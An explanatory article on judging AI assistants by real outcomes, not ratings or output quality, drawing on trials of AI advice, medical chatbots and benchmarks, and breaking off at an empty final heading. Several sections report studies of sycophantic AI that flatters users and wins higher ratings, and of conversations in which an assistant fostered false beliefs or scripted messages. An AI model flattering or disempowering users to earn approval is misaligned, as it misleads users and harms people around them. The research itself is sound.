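# Measuring AI assistance by its downstream outcomes

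## What is measured: satisfaction, outputs and outcomes

AI assistants are programs, most of them built on large language models, that answer questions, draft documents, write code and carry out other tasks on request. Their developers and the organisations that buy them usually judge them by whether users like them or whether their answers look good. Measuring an assistant by its downstream outcomes means checking what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient recovered, a student learned algebra or a business earned more. The methods come from the evaluation of social programmes, workplace training and medical treatment, where people have argued for decades about what counts as evidence that something worked.

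Suppose an advice charity helps people appeal against decisions to refuse or cut their welfare benefits. Its 40 advisers each handle 80 appeals a year, or 3,200 in total. The charity gives them an AI assistant that drafts letters to the tribunal from case notes. To judge whether this was a good idea, managers could ask the advisers to rate the assistant, which would measure satisfaction. They could have a lawyer grade the letters, which are outputs, meaning things that the assistant or its user produces. Or they could count the appeals won, which are outcomes, meaning changes in someone's situation that the outputs were meant to bring about.

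User satisfaction and outcomes can diverge. Advisers may love a tool that drafts their letters even if it doesn't help them win appeals, because the tribunal decides cases on medical evidence that no letter can supply. They may also resent an assistant that keeps asking for a missing doctor's report, yet win more appeals because of it.

### Logic models and Kirkpatrick's levels

The results chain runs from providing the assistant, to advisers using it, to the letters they send, to what changes for their clients. Programme evaluators draw such chains as logic models. The W.K. Kellogg Foundation's *Logic Model Development Guide* (2004) uses five boxes: resources, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. Outputs are the direct products of the activities. Outcomes are changes in the participants' behaviour, knowledge, skills, status or level of functioning, and impact is the wider change in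 organisations or communities that may follow years later. Readers link the boxes from left to right with "if" and "then". For example, if the charity pays for the assistant, then advisers will use it; if they use it, then the letters will improve; if the letters improve, then tribunals will allow more appeals.

Every "then" in that chain is an assumption. In 1995 the evaluation researcher Carol Weiss argued that complex community programmes were hard to evaluate because the people running them had never spelled out such assumptions, and she popularised the name "theory of change" for the full set. HM Treasury's *Magenta Book* (2026), the British government's guide to evaluation, places assumptions between the steps: who takes up the intervention, how their behaviour changes at first, and what benefits and unintended effects follow. For the charity, these might be that busy advisers open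 the tool, that they check its draft against the file before sending it, and that tribunals' decisions depend on the letter. The last assumption looks the weakest. HM Treasury also suggests writing down the opposite theory, a list of reasons why each step might fail. This takes little effort and can show a manager where to measure first.

People who evaluate workplace training separately developed a similar scheme. *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels™* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2009) traces it to articles that Donald Kirkpatrick began publishing in November 1959. The four levels are reaction (whether trainees liked the course and found it relevant), learning (whether they acquired the intended knowledge and skills), behaviour (whether they apply them at work) and results (the targeted outcomes for the organisation). Donald Kirkpatrick wanted trainers to plan in the reverse order, starting from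 the result they needed.

Most trainers did not measure behaviour or results. *An Introduction to The New World Kirkpatrick® Model* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2022) cites 2009 figures from the American Society for Training and Development, which show that about 78% of training events measured reaction, 25% measured behaviour and 15% measured results. The Kirkpatricks have a commercial interest in this gap because their firm sells help with the upper levels, but the figures come from the trade association. Their 2009 paper also reports a colleague's finding that reaction correlated with learning, and behaviour with results, but learning had no significant correlation with behaviour. This secondhand summary is weak evidence, though the finding is plausible because people may be able to do something and still not do it on the job.

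### Where common AI measures fall

The usual ways of scoring an AI assistant fit onto these schemes, with some forcing.

| Measure | How it works | Step in the results chain | Nearest Kirkpatrick level | At the charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up rating | A user clicks after an answer | Satisfaction | Reaction | An adviser rates a draft |
| Preference vote | A person sees two answers to one request and picks the better | Satisfaction, with some judgement of the output | Reaction | An adviser chooses between two drafts |
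| Benchmark score | A model answers a fixed set of questions with known answers | Output, under test conditions | None | A quiz on benefits law |
| Expert grading | A specialist scores answers against written criteria | Output | None | A lawyer grades letters |
| Time saved | Someone times or estimates the work with and without the assistant | Use of the assistant | Behaviour | Hours per appeal |
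| Results | Someone records what happened to the people concerned | Outcome | Results | Appeals won |

The analogy with training does not hold for the two rows without a Kirkpatrick level. Training works only by changing the trainee, so Kirkpatrick's second level tests what a person has learned. A drafting assistant, however, can produce a good letter without the adviser learning anything. That is a problem if the charity wants advisers who can argue a case in front of a tribunal, but not if it only wants letters.

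Expert grading assesses an output but not its effects, though it seems the safest of the cheaper measures. Learning for Sustainability's *How do we know whether AI is improving the work?* gives a composite example in which an AI tool summarises a public consultation. The summary is clear and broadly accurate, so a grader would pass it, but it reduces one disagreement to a short qualification. The organisers plan their next meeting from the summary, and the disagreement is left off the agenda and out of the record of the decision. Human summaries flatten disagreements too, so the example is not evidence against AI in particular. It does show that a grader who reads only the summary cannot detect these later effects.

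Time saved needs the same care, because its value depends on how people use it. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025) includes an invented trial in which civil servants write briefing notes for ministers. Those with an AI tool spend 3 hours 15 minutes on each note, against 4 hours 55 minutes for those without. The two groups' quality scores, based partly on ratings by independent experts who do not know which notes had AI help, are almost equal, at 80% and 81%. Both groups finish about five notes each, so the tool frees roughly eight hours per person, but the trial does not record how people use that time. It also does not measure the quality of decision making, which is the final outcome in the example's theory of change.

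Which box a measure belongs in also depends on the purpose of the work. In another invented case in the same *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, a government website adds a chatbot, and user satisfaction appears in the last box, as an impact. That is defensible if the department wants to provide a pleasant service. But if it wants people to claim what the law entitles them to, a satisfied user with a wrong answer counts as a failure, and satisfaction belongs much earlier in the chain.

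### What would have happened anyway

Counting outcomes doesn't show whether the assistant caused them. Suppose the charity won 60% of its appeals last year and 63% this year, with the assistant. The tribunal may have changed its rules, or this year's cases may have been easier. To measure the assistant's effect, the charity needs the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same people or tasks without the assistant. Nobody can observe that directly, so evaluators look for a comparison group that stands in for it.

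The most reliable way to get one is a randomised trial, a study that randomly decides which people or tasks get the assistant, so that the two groups otherwise differ only by chance. The charity could draw lots, give the tool to 20 advisers and make the other 20 wait. The *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* points out that this is easier with software than with, say, a new road, because the evaluator can control who has access and when. Where everyone already has access, evaluators can randomise encouragement or training instead.

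The meaning of the result also depends on what the comparison group uses. If the advisers waiting for the assistant use good letter templates, the trial compares the assistant with templates. If half of them quietly paste their notes into a public chatbot, the trial compares the assistant with a mix of another AI tool and no AI tool.

Chance still affects the result. If advisers with the assistant win 63% of their 1,600 appeals and the others win 60% of theirs, the best estimate of the benefit is 3 percentage points, but a different sample of advisers and cases would have given a different number. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range around the estimate. If the study were repeated many times, 95% of the 95% intervals calculated would contain the true effect. Here the interval runs from about −0.4 to +6.4 points if every appeal counts as an independent case, so the result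 is compatible with no benefit and also with about a hundred extra wins. The interval should be wider, because appeals handled by the same adviser tend to have similar outcomes.

Some people who measure results do not want a counterfactual. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick say outright that they do not believe in trying to isolate the effect of training. They advise building a "chain of evidence", from reaction up to results, to persuade managers that the whole effort was worthwhile. That may be enough to defend a training budget, but the charity cannot use it to decide whether to renew the licence, because every step could look encouraging in a year when results were improving anyway, even if the assistant was useless.

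### Frameworks for generative AI

Evaluators of aid projects have since adapted these levels of measurement for AI. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, proposed four levels for evaluating products such as tutoring apps and health helplines. The top level compares outcomes with what would have happened without the product. The framework began at the Agency Fund, a philanthropic funder. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) then turned it into practical instructions, with contributions from 30 experts in computer science, economics and other fields.

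The first level, model evaluation, tests whether the AI system performs as intended. The team collects at least 30 to 50 typical questions with ideal answers and scores the system's answers against them. In an example from Abrol and colleagues, a user of a helpline for pregnant women reports a headache, vomiting and trouble seeing, and the system offers to connect her to a nurse. The answer scores 5 out of 5 for relevance, 4 for empathy and 5 for completeness, or 93% overall, but this score does not measure whether a nurse picked up.

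Product evaluation, the second level, measures whether people start using the product and come back to it. User evaluation measures whether it changes what they think, feel and do. Impact evaluation measures whether it improves the outcome, compared with a group that did not have it. At the charity, evaluators would check whether the assistant cites the right regulation, whether advisers still open it after the first month, whether they seek the evidence it flags as missing, and whether they win more appeals than colleagues without it.

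FarmerChat, an advice service from the non-profit Digital Green, has more evidence on its outputs and use than on its outcomes. *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, a Center for Global Development paper co-written by Digital Green's chief executive, reports that the service reaches around 1.6 million farmers in six countries. Extra training raised the share of correct material the model retrieved on one crop-advice benchmark from 0.26 to above 0.5. Dropping a lengthy registration form raised completed sign-ups by 21 percent. Some users had longer sessions, though according to the paper this could reflect confusion. About seven in ten users in a Kenyan survey reported acting on the advice, but the survey probably missed many farmers who had given up on the service. There are no results yet for harvests or incomes because the randomised trials are still under way.

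But trials at the fourth level are feasible. Abrol and colleagues describe a trial in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo that tested Letrus, an AI platform that comments on students' essays. Students with Letrus wrote more essays and scored higher on national writing tests than students without it, and the state then extended the platform to all its schools.

Evaluators disagree about when to run such a trial. Abrol and colleagues warn funders against asking for one too early, since a product that nobody uses will not change anyone's life. IDinsight's *Adapting evaluation strategies in the era of generative AI* recommends first making sure the product works, then running an impact evaluation to set a baseline, and only then relying on quick experiments and proxy measures until enough has changed to justify another trial. IDinsight's sequence costs more at the start. One strong argument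 for it is that a team cannot know whether its quick measures track the outcome until it has measured the outcome at least once.

### Why the cheap measures dominate

Most assistants never reach the fourth level, for practical reasons. A tribunal may take months to decide an appeal, while users can rate a conversation in seconds. Every conversation can carry a rating button and software can grade every answer, but someone has to match appeal decisions, held in another organisation's files, to the letters. Benchmark scores are also easier to compare because every model answers the same questions, whereas a charity's win rate depends on its clients, its advisers and its local tribunal. For outcome studies, the Center for Global Development advises testing a single frozen version or a small number of versions, so developers who follow this advice have to hold back improvements while the results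 come in.

Developers use ratings to train AI assistants as well as to track their performance. They collect people's ratings or votes, build a scoring program that predicts them, and adjust the assistant until its answers score higher.

This exposes ratings to Goodhart's law: once people target a measure, it tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. If the charity paid advisers for each letter, they would write more, shorter letters. Likewise, an assistant trained on ratings can become better at pleasing advisers without becoming better at helping them win appeals. Outcome measures are also vulnerable, because advisers under pressure to raise the win rate can turn away people with difficult cases. The charity's figures will then improve while those people go to the tribunal alone.

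## When user satisfaction can stand in for benefit

Ratings are inexpensive, and they also draw on users' knowledge of what they wanted from a conversation, which an outside grader has to guess. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister may want help mending it or may just want to complain, and the two transcripts can look alike. At the advice charity, an adviser may reject a well-written draft because it mentions a diagnosis that her client asked her to leave out. A lawyer grading the letter could not know about that request.

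Relying on ratings also lets users judge the product for themselves. Suppose adults keep choosing an assistant and say they are glad to have it, but an evaluator marks it down because their scores on a well-being questionnaire did not change. The evaluator has put her own idea of a good life ahead of theirs, which may be justified but requires an argument.

Choice seems to be part of the benefit. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), the people who rated an AI's emotional support highly were mainly those who had asked for an AI and got one. Differences in how empathetic the AI's replies were, as scored by another language model, did not explain this. The extra comfort is real for a person who wants it, whatever its source, but it makes it harder for a developer to compare two models by their ratings, which depend partly on who gives them.

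When people use AI for games, stories or company, enjoyment is much of what they want, so a satisfaction score comes close to measuring the outcome. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people chat with an AI system and 193 write journal entries on the same topics, which ranged from gratitude to depression. The people who chatted reported being happier "right now" on nine of the twelve topics, and the difference was larger for the gloomier ones. Some of the difference may be due to time, since each chat lasted about five minutes and each journal entry about one. The question also covers only the moment after the chat. Someone who talks to an AI every evening because she is lonely probably cares whether she is less lonely next month, and she can't know that when she rates the chat.

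### How to test it

User satisfaction can stand in for benefit when higher ratings go with better measured outcomes. There are two ways to check this, and they can give opposite answers. An analyst can compare users, to see whether those who rate the assistant highly also do better, or compare versions, to see whether the one with the higher average rating produces better results.

Suppose a charity tries two versions of its drafting assistant. Advisers rate version A 4.5 out of 5 on average and win 60% of their appeals with it. They rate version B 4.0 and win 63%. Experienced advisers rate both versions higher than newcomers do, and they win more appeals whichever version they use. An analyst who looks only at the advisers using version A will see that those who rate it higher also win more, conclude that ratings track results, and recommend version A, even though advisers win fewer appeals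 with it. To choose between the versions, the charity needs to randomly assign advisers to each and compare the results.

That comparison also works only if the ratings differ. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of chat assistant users, the top three products had almost identical satisfaction scores, and paying ChatGPT users were no more satisfied than free users. The survey was small, with 48 people in its largest occupational group (software developers), so it could have missed modest differences. But a buyer choosing among those three products would learn very little from their scores.

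### Courses and doctors

Many universities use student ratings to judge lecturers, so they have tested for decades whether those ratings track learning. The usual study takes a large course taught in parallel sections by different lecturers and compares each section's average rating with its average exam result. Each lecturer is in effect like one version of an AI assistant. Early reviews found small to moderate correlations. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017), in *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness*, reanalysed that evidence and concluded that ratings and learning are not related. According to Campus Morning Mail's *It’s the learning not the liking that matters*, they attributed the earlier results to small studies and publication bias, and found little or no correlation in the large studies.

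One reason may be that learning often feels bad while it happens. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, randomly assigned Harvard physics students to either a polished lecture or a class where they worked through problems on the same material. The students who worked through problems scored higher on a test afterwards but felt they had learned less.

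The best-known result in medicine comes from *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), which followed about 52,000 American adults. After adjustment for health and other differences, the most satisfied quarter of patients had more hospital admissions, higher costs and a 26% higher risk of death than the least satisfied quarter. The study was observational, and seriously ill people may see more of their doctors and think better of them, an effect that adjustment may not remove. The study therefore does not show that pleasing patients harms them, but a hospital that used satisfaction as a proxy for health would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

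### Trials of AI advice and company

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. In July 2025, 2,302 people in the UK each spent 20 minutes talking to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Eight groups discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships. These groups differed in the model's instructions and in whether it had any information about the person. A ninth group, the control, discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants returned, said whether they had followed the advice, and repeated questionnaires on mood, anxiety, sleep and general well-being.

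Of the people who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The rate stayed above 60% even when the advice concerned serious matters. But at follow-up, the advice groups' well-being was no better than the hobby group's, with an estimated difference of −0.02 on the combined well-being score (95% interval −0.07 to 0.04). Immediately after the conversation, the advice groups had been slightly worse off, by 0.09, so anyone who measured well-being only then would have ranked conversations about hobbies above help with a problem.

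The hobby group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial compares two kinds of AI conversation and can't show whether either is better than no AI. The advice-following figures are also self-reported, and participants may have felt that the researchers hoped for a yes.

This trial shows how the test across users can mislead. People who said they had followed the advice later rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who had not, and their well-being improved more. The pattern was just as strong among people who had followed suggestions about their hobbies, but a company with data from only the advice groups could present it as proof that its advice works. Motivated people may both act on suggestions and feel better, or some people may give cheerful answers to every question.

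Comparing groups gives a better account of users' judgement. At follow-up, the researchers asked for hindsight feedback, a rating people give after they have seen the consequences: "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" The advice and hobby groups gave about the same answers, which agrees with the questionnaires. When the model had personal details, people who followed its advice valued it slightly more, and well-being at follow-up was also slightly higher. Some agreement is to be expected because the same people completed both measures in one sitting. Immediate feedback, which people give at the end of a conversation before they know its consequences, did less well on the related question of whether people would follow the advice. Ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was did not reliably predict this, although people's stated intention to follow it did.

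A second trial by several of the same researchers comes closest to a clean comparison between versions of a model. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B by adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity at different strengths. The versions ranged from cold and formal to one that joked, confided and behaved as though it wanted a friendship. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, which they talked to for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

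On scales from 0 to 100, people rated the friendlier versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the colder ones. But their emotional health, which combined measures of depression, anxiety and well-being, differed by 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). Their social health, which covered loneliness and contact with others, differed by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). Those intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a small effect over a month. The friendlier versions' lead on engagement also shrank, from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A developer who collects votes on single conversations would see the 11-point lead.

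The wording of the question mattered, however. People rated the helpfulness of the friendlier and colder versions within a quarter of a point of each other, which fits the absence of any health benefit. The trial also assigned some people to talk about emotional matters and others about politics. The emotional conversations scored 2.1 points higher on likeability but 4.3 points lower on helpfulness, and people assigned to them ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who talked about politics. In both comparisons, helpfulness ratings matched the health measures better than likeability ratings did. Two comparisons are not many, but they suggest that an organisation that can ask only one question would do better to ask whether the assistant helped than whether people liked it.

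### Approval in real conversations

Trials like these reach a few thousand volunteers. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, can study far more people, though without random assignment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a Claude model to classify 1.5 million conversations by their potential for disempowerment, meaning that they could lead someone to believe false things, adopt value judgements not really their own, or act against their own values. An example of the last is a person who asks for the exact words of a message to an ex-partner and sends them unchanged. Severe cases were rare. Anthropic puts them at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions.

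The researchers measured users' opinions with a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, of all three kinds, received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. The share was below average when there were signs that a user had already acted on a value judgement taken from Claude or sent a message Claude had scripted. Some of these users told Claude that they had immediately regretted sending a message.

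The exception was people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, who still gave more thumbs up than average. Some believed in elaborate conspiracies and had ended relationships or lost money as a result, and most of them showed no regret. The harm could not have shown up in their ratings, because part of the harm was that they couldn't see it.

The reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The classifier could tell that someone had acted only if they said so in the same conversation, often while expressing regret, and people expressing regret seldom give a thumbs up. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how those who did would have rated a more careful reply. The first problem applies less to the higher approval for conversations that merely had the potential, which Sharma and colleagues found across all the subjects people discussed.

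They also checked whether this preference carries over into the scoring program that Anthropic uses in training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and selected the ones the program scored highest. This made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common. Anthropic trains the program to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have cancelled the bias in raw approval.

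### Flattery and the person who gives no rating

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to agree with users and flatter them, and it led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how it affects people's intentions towards others. In two of their three experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either backed them or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

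After the live conversations, people who had talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The imagined disputes produced larger effects. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones. Participants still rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the flattering model more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants judged the two kinds of model equally objective, so they do not seem to have noticed the flattery and allowed for it.

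If the outcome that matters is whether users make amends, ratings rank the two models in the wrong order. The user enjoys feeling right, while much of the harm falls on a partner, friend or colleague who doesn't rate the response.

One reason for caution is that Cheng and colleagues measured mostly intentions, after a single conversation. They also heard only one side of each conflict in the live chats, and a person who was blameless has less to apologise for. They compared approval with disapproval, without a neutral model, so the gap could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them contrite, or both. Their estimate that 11 leading models endorse users' actions 49% more often than people do depends on which people the models are compared with. In their response to the letter *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, they accept that any single human baseline is imperfect,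 because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider at different times.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) adds the missing neutral model. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral one did. That suggests criticism partly explains the earlier result. A longer study in the same paper did find a harm. The researchers had 1,364 Americans either talk to a flattering, neutral or challenging AI about personal matters 12 times over three weeks, or use no AI. People with the flattering version felt better after their conversations and found them more helpful than people with the neutral version did. But they were less satisfied with their dealings with real people, at 5.51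 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, although they spent as much time with them. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure. Still, it limits what rewording the question can achieve, since people also rated the version with the worse result as more helpful.

When 500 other people tried all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose another style to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A preference vote alone would have favored the flattering model without recording these reasons.

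### When a rating is informative

These results fit the rule that a rating is good evidence of benefit when the user can see the result, sees it before giving the rating, and is the person it affects. Nobody has tested this rule directly, but it accounts for the failures fairly well. Students cannot easily tell how much they have learned, and a person who has adopted a false belief cannot see that it is false. People rating a friendly chatbot on the first day do not know how they will feel after a month. When an AI encourages people not to apologise, someone else bears much of the harm.

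| Use | Can the user see the result? | How soon? | Who bears it? | What a rating is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A word game or a bedtime story | Yes | At once | The user | Close to the outcome itself |
| Repairing a spreadsheet formula | Usually, by checking the totals | Minutes | Mostly the user | Good, if the user checks before rating |
| Learning algebra | Only by working without help | Weeks | The student | Poor without a test |
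| Advice about a quarrel | In part | Days or longer | The user and the other person | Poor on its own |
| Drafting an appeal letter | Yes, in the tribunal's decision | Months | The client | Poor for appeals won, fair for ease of use |

The same product can fall into several rows, so a company that reports one satisfaction score for a general assistant is averaging over uses for which the score means different things. It should at least report a separate score for each use.

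Ratings can also fail where they should work under the rule. For example, people misjudge how much time an assistant saves them, even though they seem well placed to see it. A cautious evaluator will therefore use the rule only to decide where ratings are worth checking against outcomes.

The charity can make its ratings more informative by asking advisers about things they can observe. An adviser who has just edited a draft can say whether it cited the right regulation and how many facts she had to correct, which is more useful than a thumbs up for the whole letter. The charity could also survey clients after the decision arrives. Clients would then know the result, and they are the people it affects, but a client who wins still cannot know whether she would have won without the assistant.

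## When output quality can stand in for benefit

Grading the output avoids some of the problems with ratings. A lawyer who marks the charity's letters did not ask for them, has no reason to feel flattered by them and can mark them without knowing which ones had AI help. The charity can also have each new version of the assistant draft letters for the same 50 case files, so that a change in the score reflects a change in the assistant and not an easier month of cases.

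For some work, once you have measured the quality of the output, there is little else to measure. A mathematician who wants to know whether a theorem is true needs a proof, and a computer can check every step of it. Passing tests is almost as good a measure of a program's benefit, but tests cover only what someone thought to test, and customers don't benefit from code that a company never releases.

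A person who gets a working program may also need to understand how it works. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) had 40 experienced freelance developers build web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded keystrokes and screens, divided each developer's work into steps, and had a language model estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is (*m* − *n*)/*m*, where *n* is the number of steps the developer took and *m* is the estimate without AI. A developer who took six steps when the estimate was ten would score 0.4.

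The score averaged 0.45 for developers given one hour and 0.31 for those given four. Afterwards, each developer answered ten questions about how their own code met the specification, and those who had offloaded more generally did worse. A few with fairly high scores still understood their code well because they had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task. This doesn't prove that offloading causes poor understanding, since a developer in a hurry may both delegate more and read less. But two developers can submit equally good programs even if only one of them could repair their own program a month later, and grading the programs won't reveal that difference.

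### Expert graders and simulated patients

For GDPval, a test that OpenAI published in September 2025, experienced people from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and completed each task themselves. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared a model's work with the human's, without knowing which was which. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported rates of 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

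Those figures are good evidence that models can produce professional documents from a full brief. But getting the brief is often much of the job. GDPval supplies the files and instructions that an employee might have to coax out of a client, and OpenAI acknowledged at launch that the benchmark leaves out this kind of back-and-forth.

In Microsoft's diagnosis study, published in *Science* in October 2026, the AI had to find its own information. The system, MAI-DxO, chooses questions about a patient's history, orders tests and revises its working diagnosis as results arrive. It does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis 83% of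 the time on 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians did so 36% of the time with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

This is a large lead, even allowing for the physicians having worked alone, when a hospital would probably bring in specialists for such cases. But it is a lead in diagnosing written cases, where the answers to the system's questions do not depend on what a frightened patient remembers and nobody receives treatment at the end. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians. The study will add real patients' answers, but it will still test output because it compares assessments.

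Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (May 2026) reported that an OpenAI model had reached a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, against 55% for physicians. Commenting on research of this kind, David Reich, chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai Health System in New York, told reporters that the model was quite accurate and possibly ready for use. TechSpot quotes him as saying that the open question is how to bring it into clinical work in ways that improve care.

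### How people lost the right answer

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's medical accuracy reaches an ordinary user. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday illness, including one in which a student's severe headache starts at the cinema. They agreed on the right response to each from five options: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

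The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine being the patient, choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned each person to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, who could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

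Given the full text of a scenario, the models alone named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group, who looked things up in their usual way, chose the right response about as often as the people using models, but they named a relevant condition more often, in somewhat under half of cases. Their odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of the people using models (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

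The conversations show where the right answers went missing.

| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

On average, the second row is about 26 percentage points lower than the first. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One person with the gallstones scenario never mentioned where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

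Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar descriptions. It told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which to a doctor suggests bleeding around the brain.

The second loss was larger, at 34 points or more, and happened after the model had named a relevant condition. The models mentioned 2.21 possible conditions per conversation on average, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have worked almost as well. Participants therefore seem to have had little ability to tell good suggestions from bad, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

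The scoring may explain part of the gap between models and people. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, which favored long lists, and participants wrote short ones. But list length doesn't affect the scores for choice of response, where GPT-4o and Command R+ on their own still did better than any group of participants.

GPT-4o did better than Llama 3 when tested alone, choosing the right response in 64.7% of cases compared with 48.8%, but people using either model did about as well as the control group. A health service that picked GPT-4o for its 16-point lead would therefore have gained nothing that this study could detect. GPT-4o's users were still more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical questions.

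### What exam questions and simulated users missed

Developers often rely on benchmarks to find weaknesses before release, so Bean and colleagues checked whether a benchmark would have found this one. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a collection drawn from medical licensing exams. For each scenario, they compared a model's score on the matching questions with the scores of people who had used it, and found that the two were largely unrelated. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

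The researchers also tried replacing the human participants with a language model, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. They told GPT-4o to act as a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each of the three assistants about every scenario, for 300 conversations in all. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, nearly twice the rate of real users, and chose the right response in 57.3%. They were also far too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or all ten chose a wrong one.

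Scenarios that were easy for simulated patients were only slightly more likely to be easy for real people choosing a response, and for naming conditions there was no relationship. With only ten scenarios per model, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate relationship. It is harder to dismiss the fact that simulated patients did much better overall than real people. A developer who trusted the simulation would have expected the models to help people much more than they did.

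### Would newer models do better?

All three models date from 2024, and the researchers collected their data between August and October of that year, so 34.5% is not a reliable success rate for people using a current assistant. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, though they think it is unclear whether higher benchmark scores will help real users.

More medical knowledge could not have closed much of the gap, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the full scenario. Improvements in conversation seem more promising. MAI-DxO chooses its own questions, and an assistant for the public that did the same could ask where the pain is when the user doesn't think to mention it. An assistant that ended with one clear instruction, and a reason for it, would also leave the user with less to sort out. These are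 reasons to expect better results, but another experiment is needed to show whether people get them.

That experiment would not be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, which comes to about £2,900 for the people whose answers they analysed, and they have published their data and scenarios. A developer would still want to write new scenarios, since the published ones may be in current models' training data.

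### Doctors who follow wrong answers

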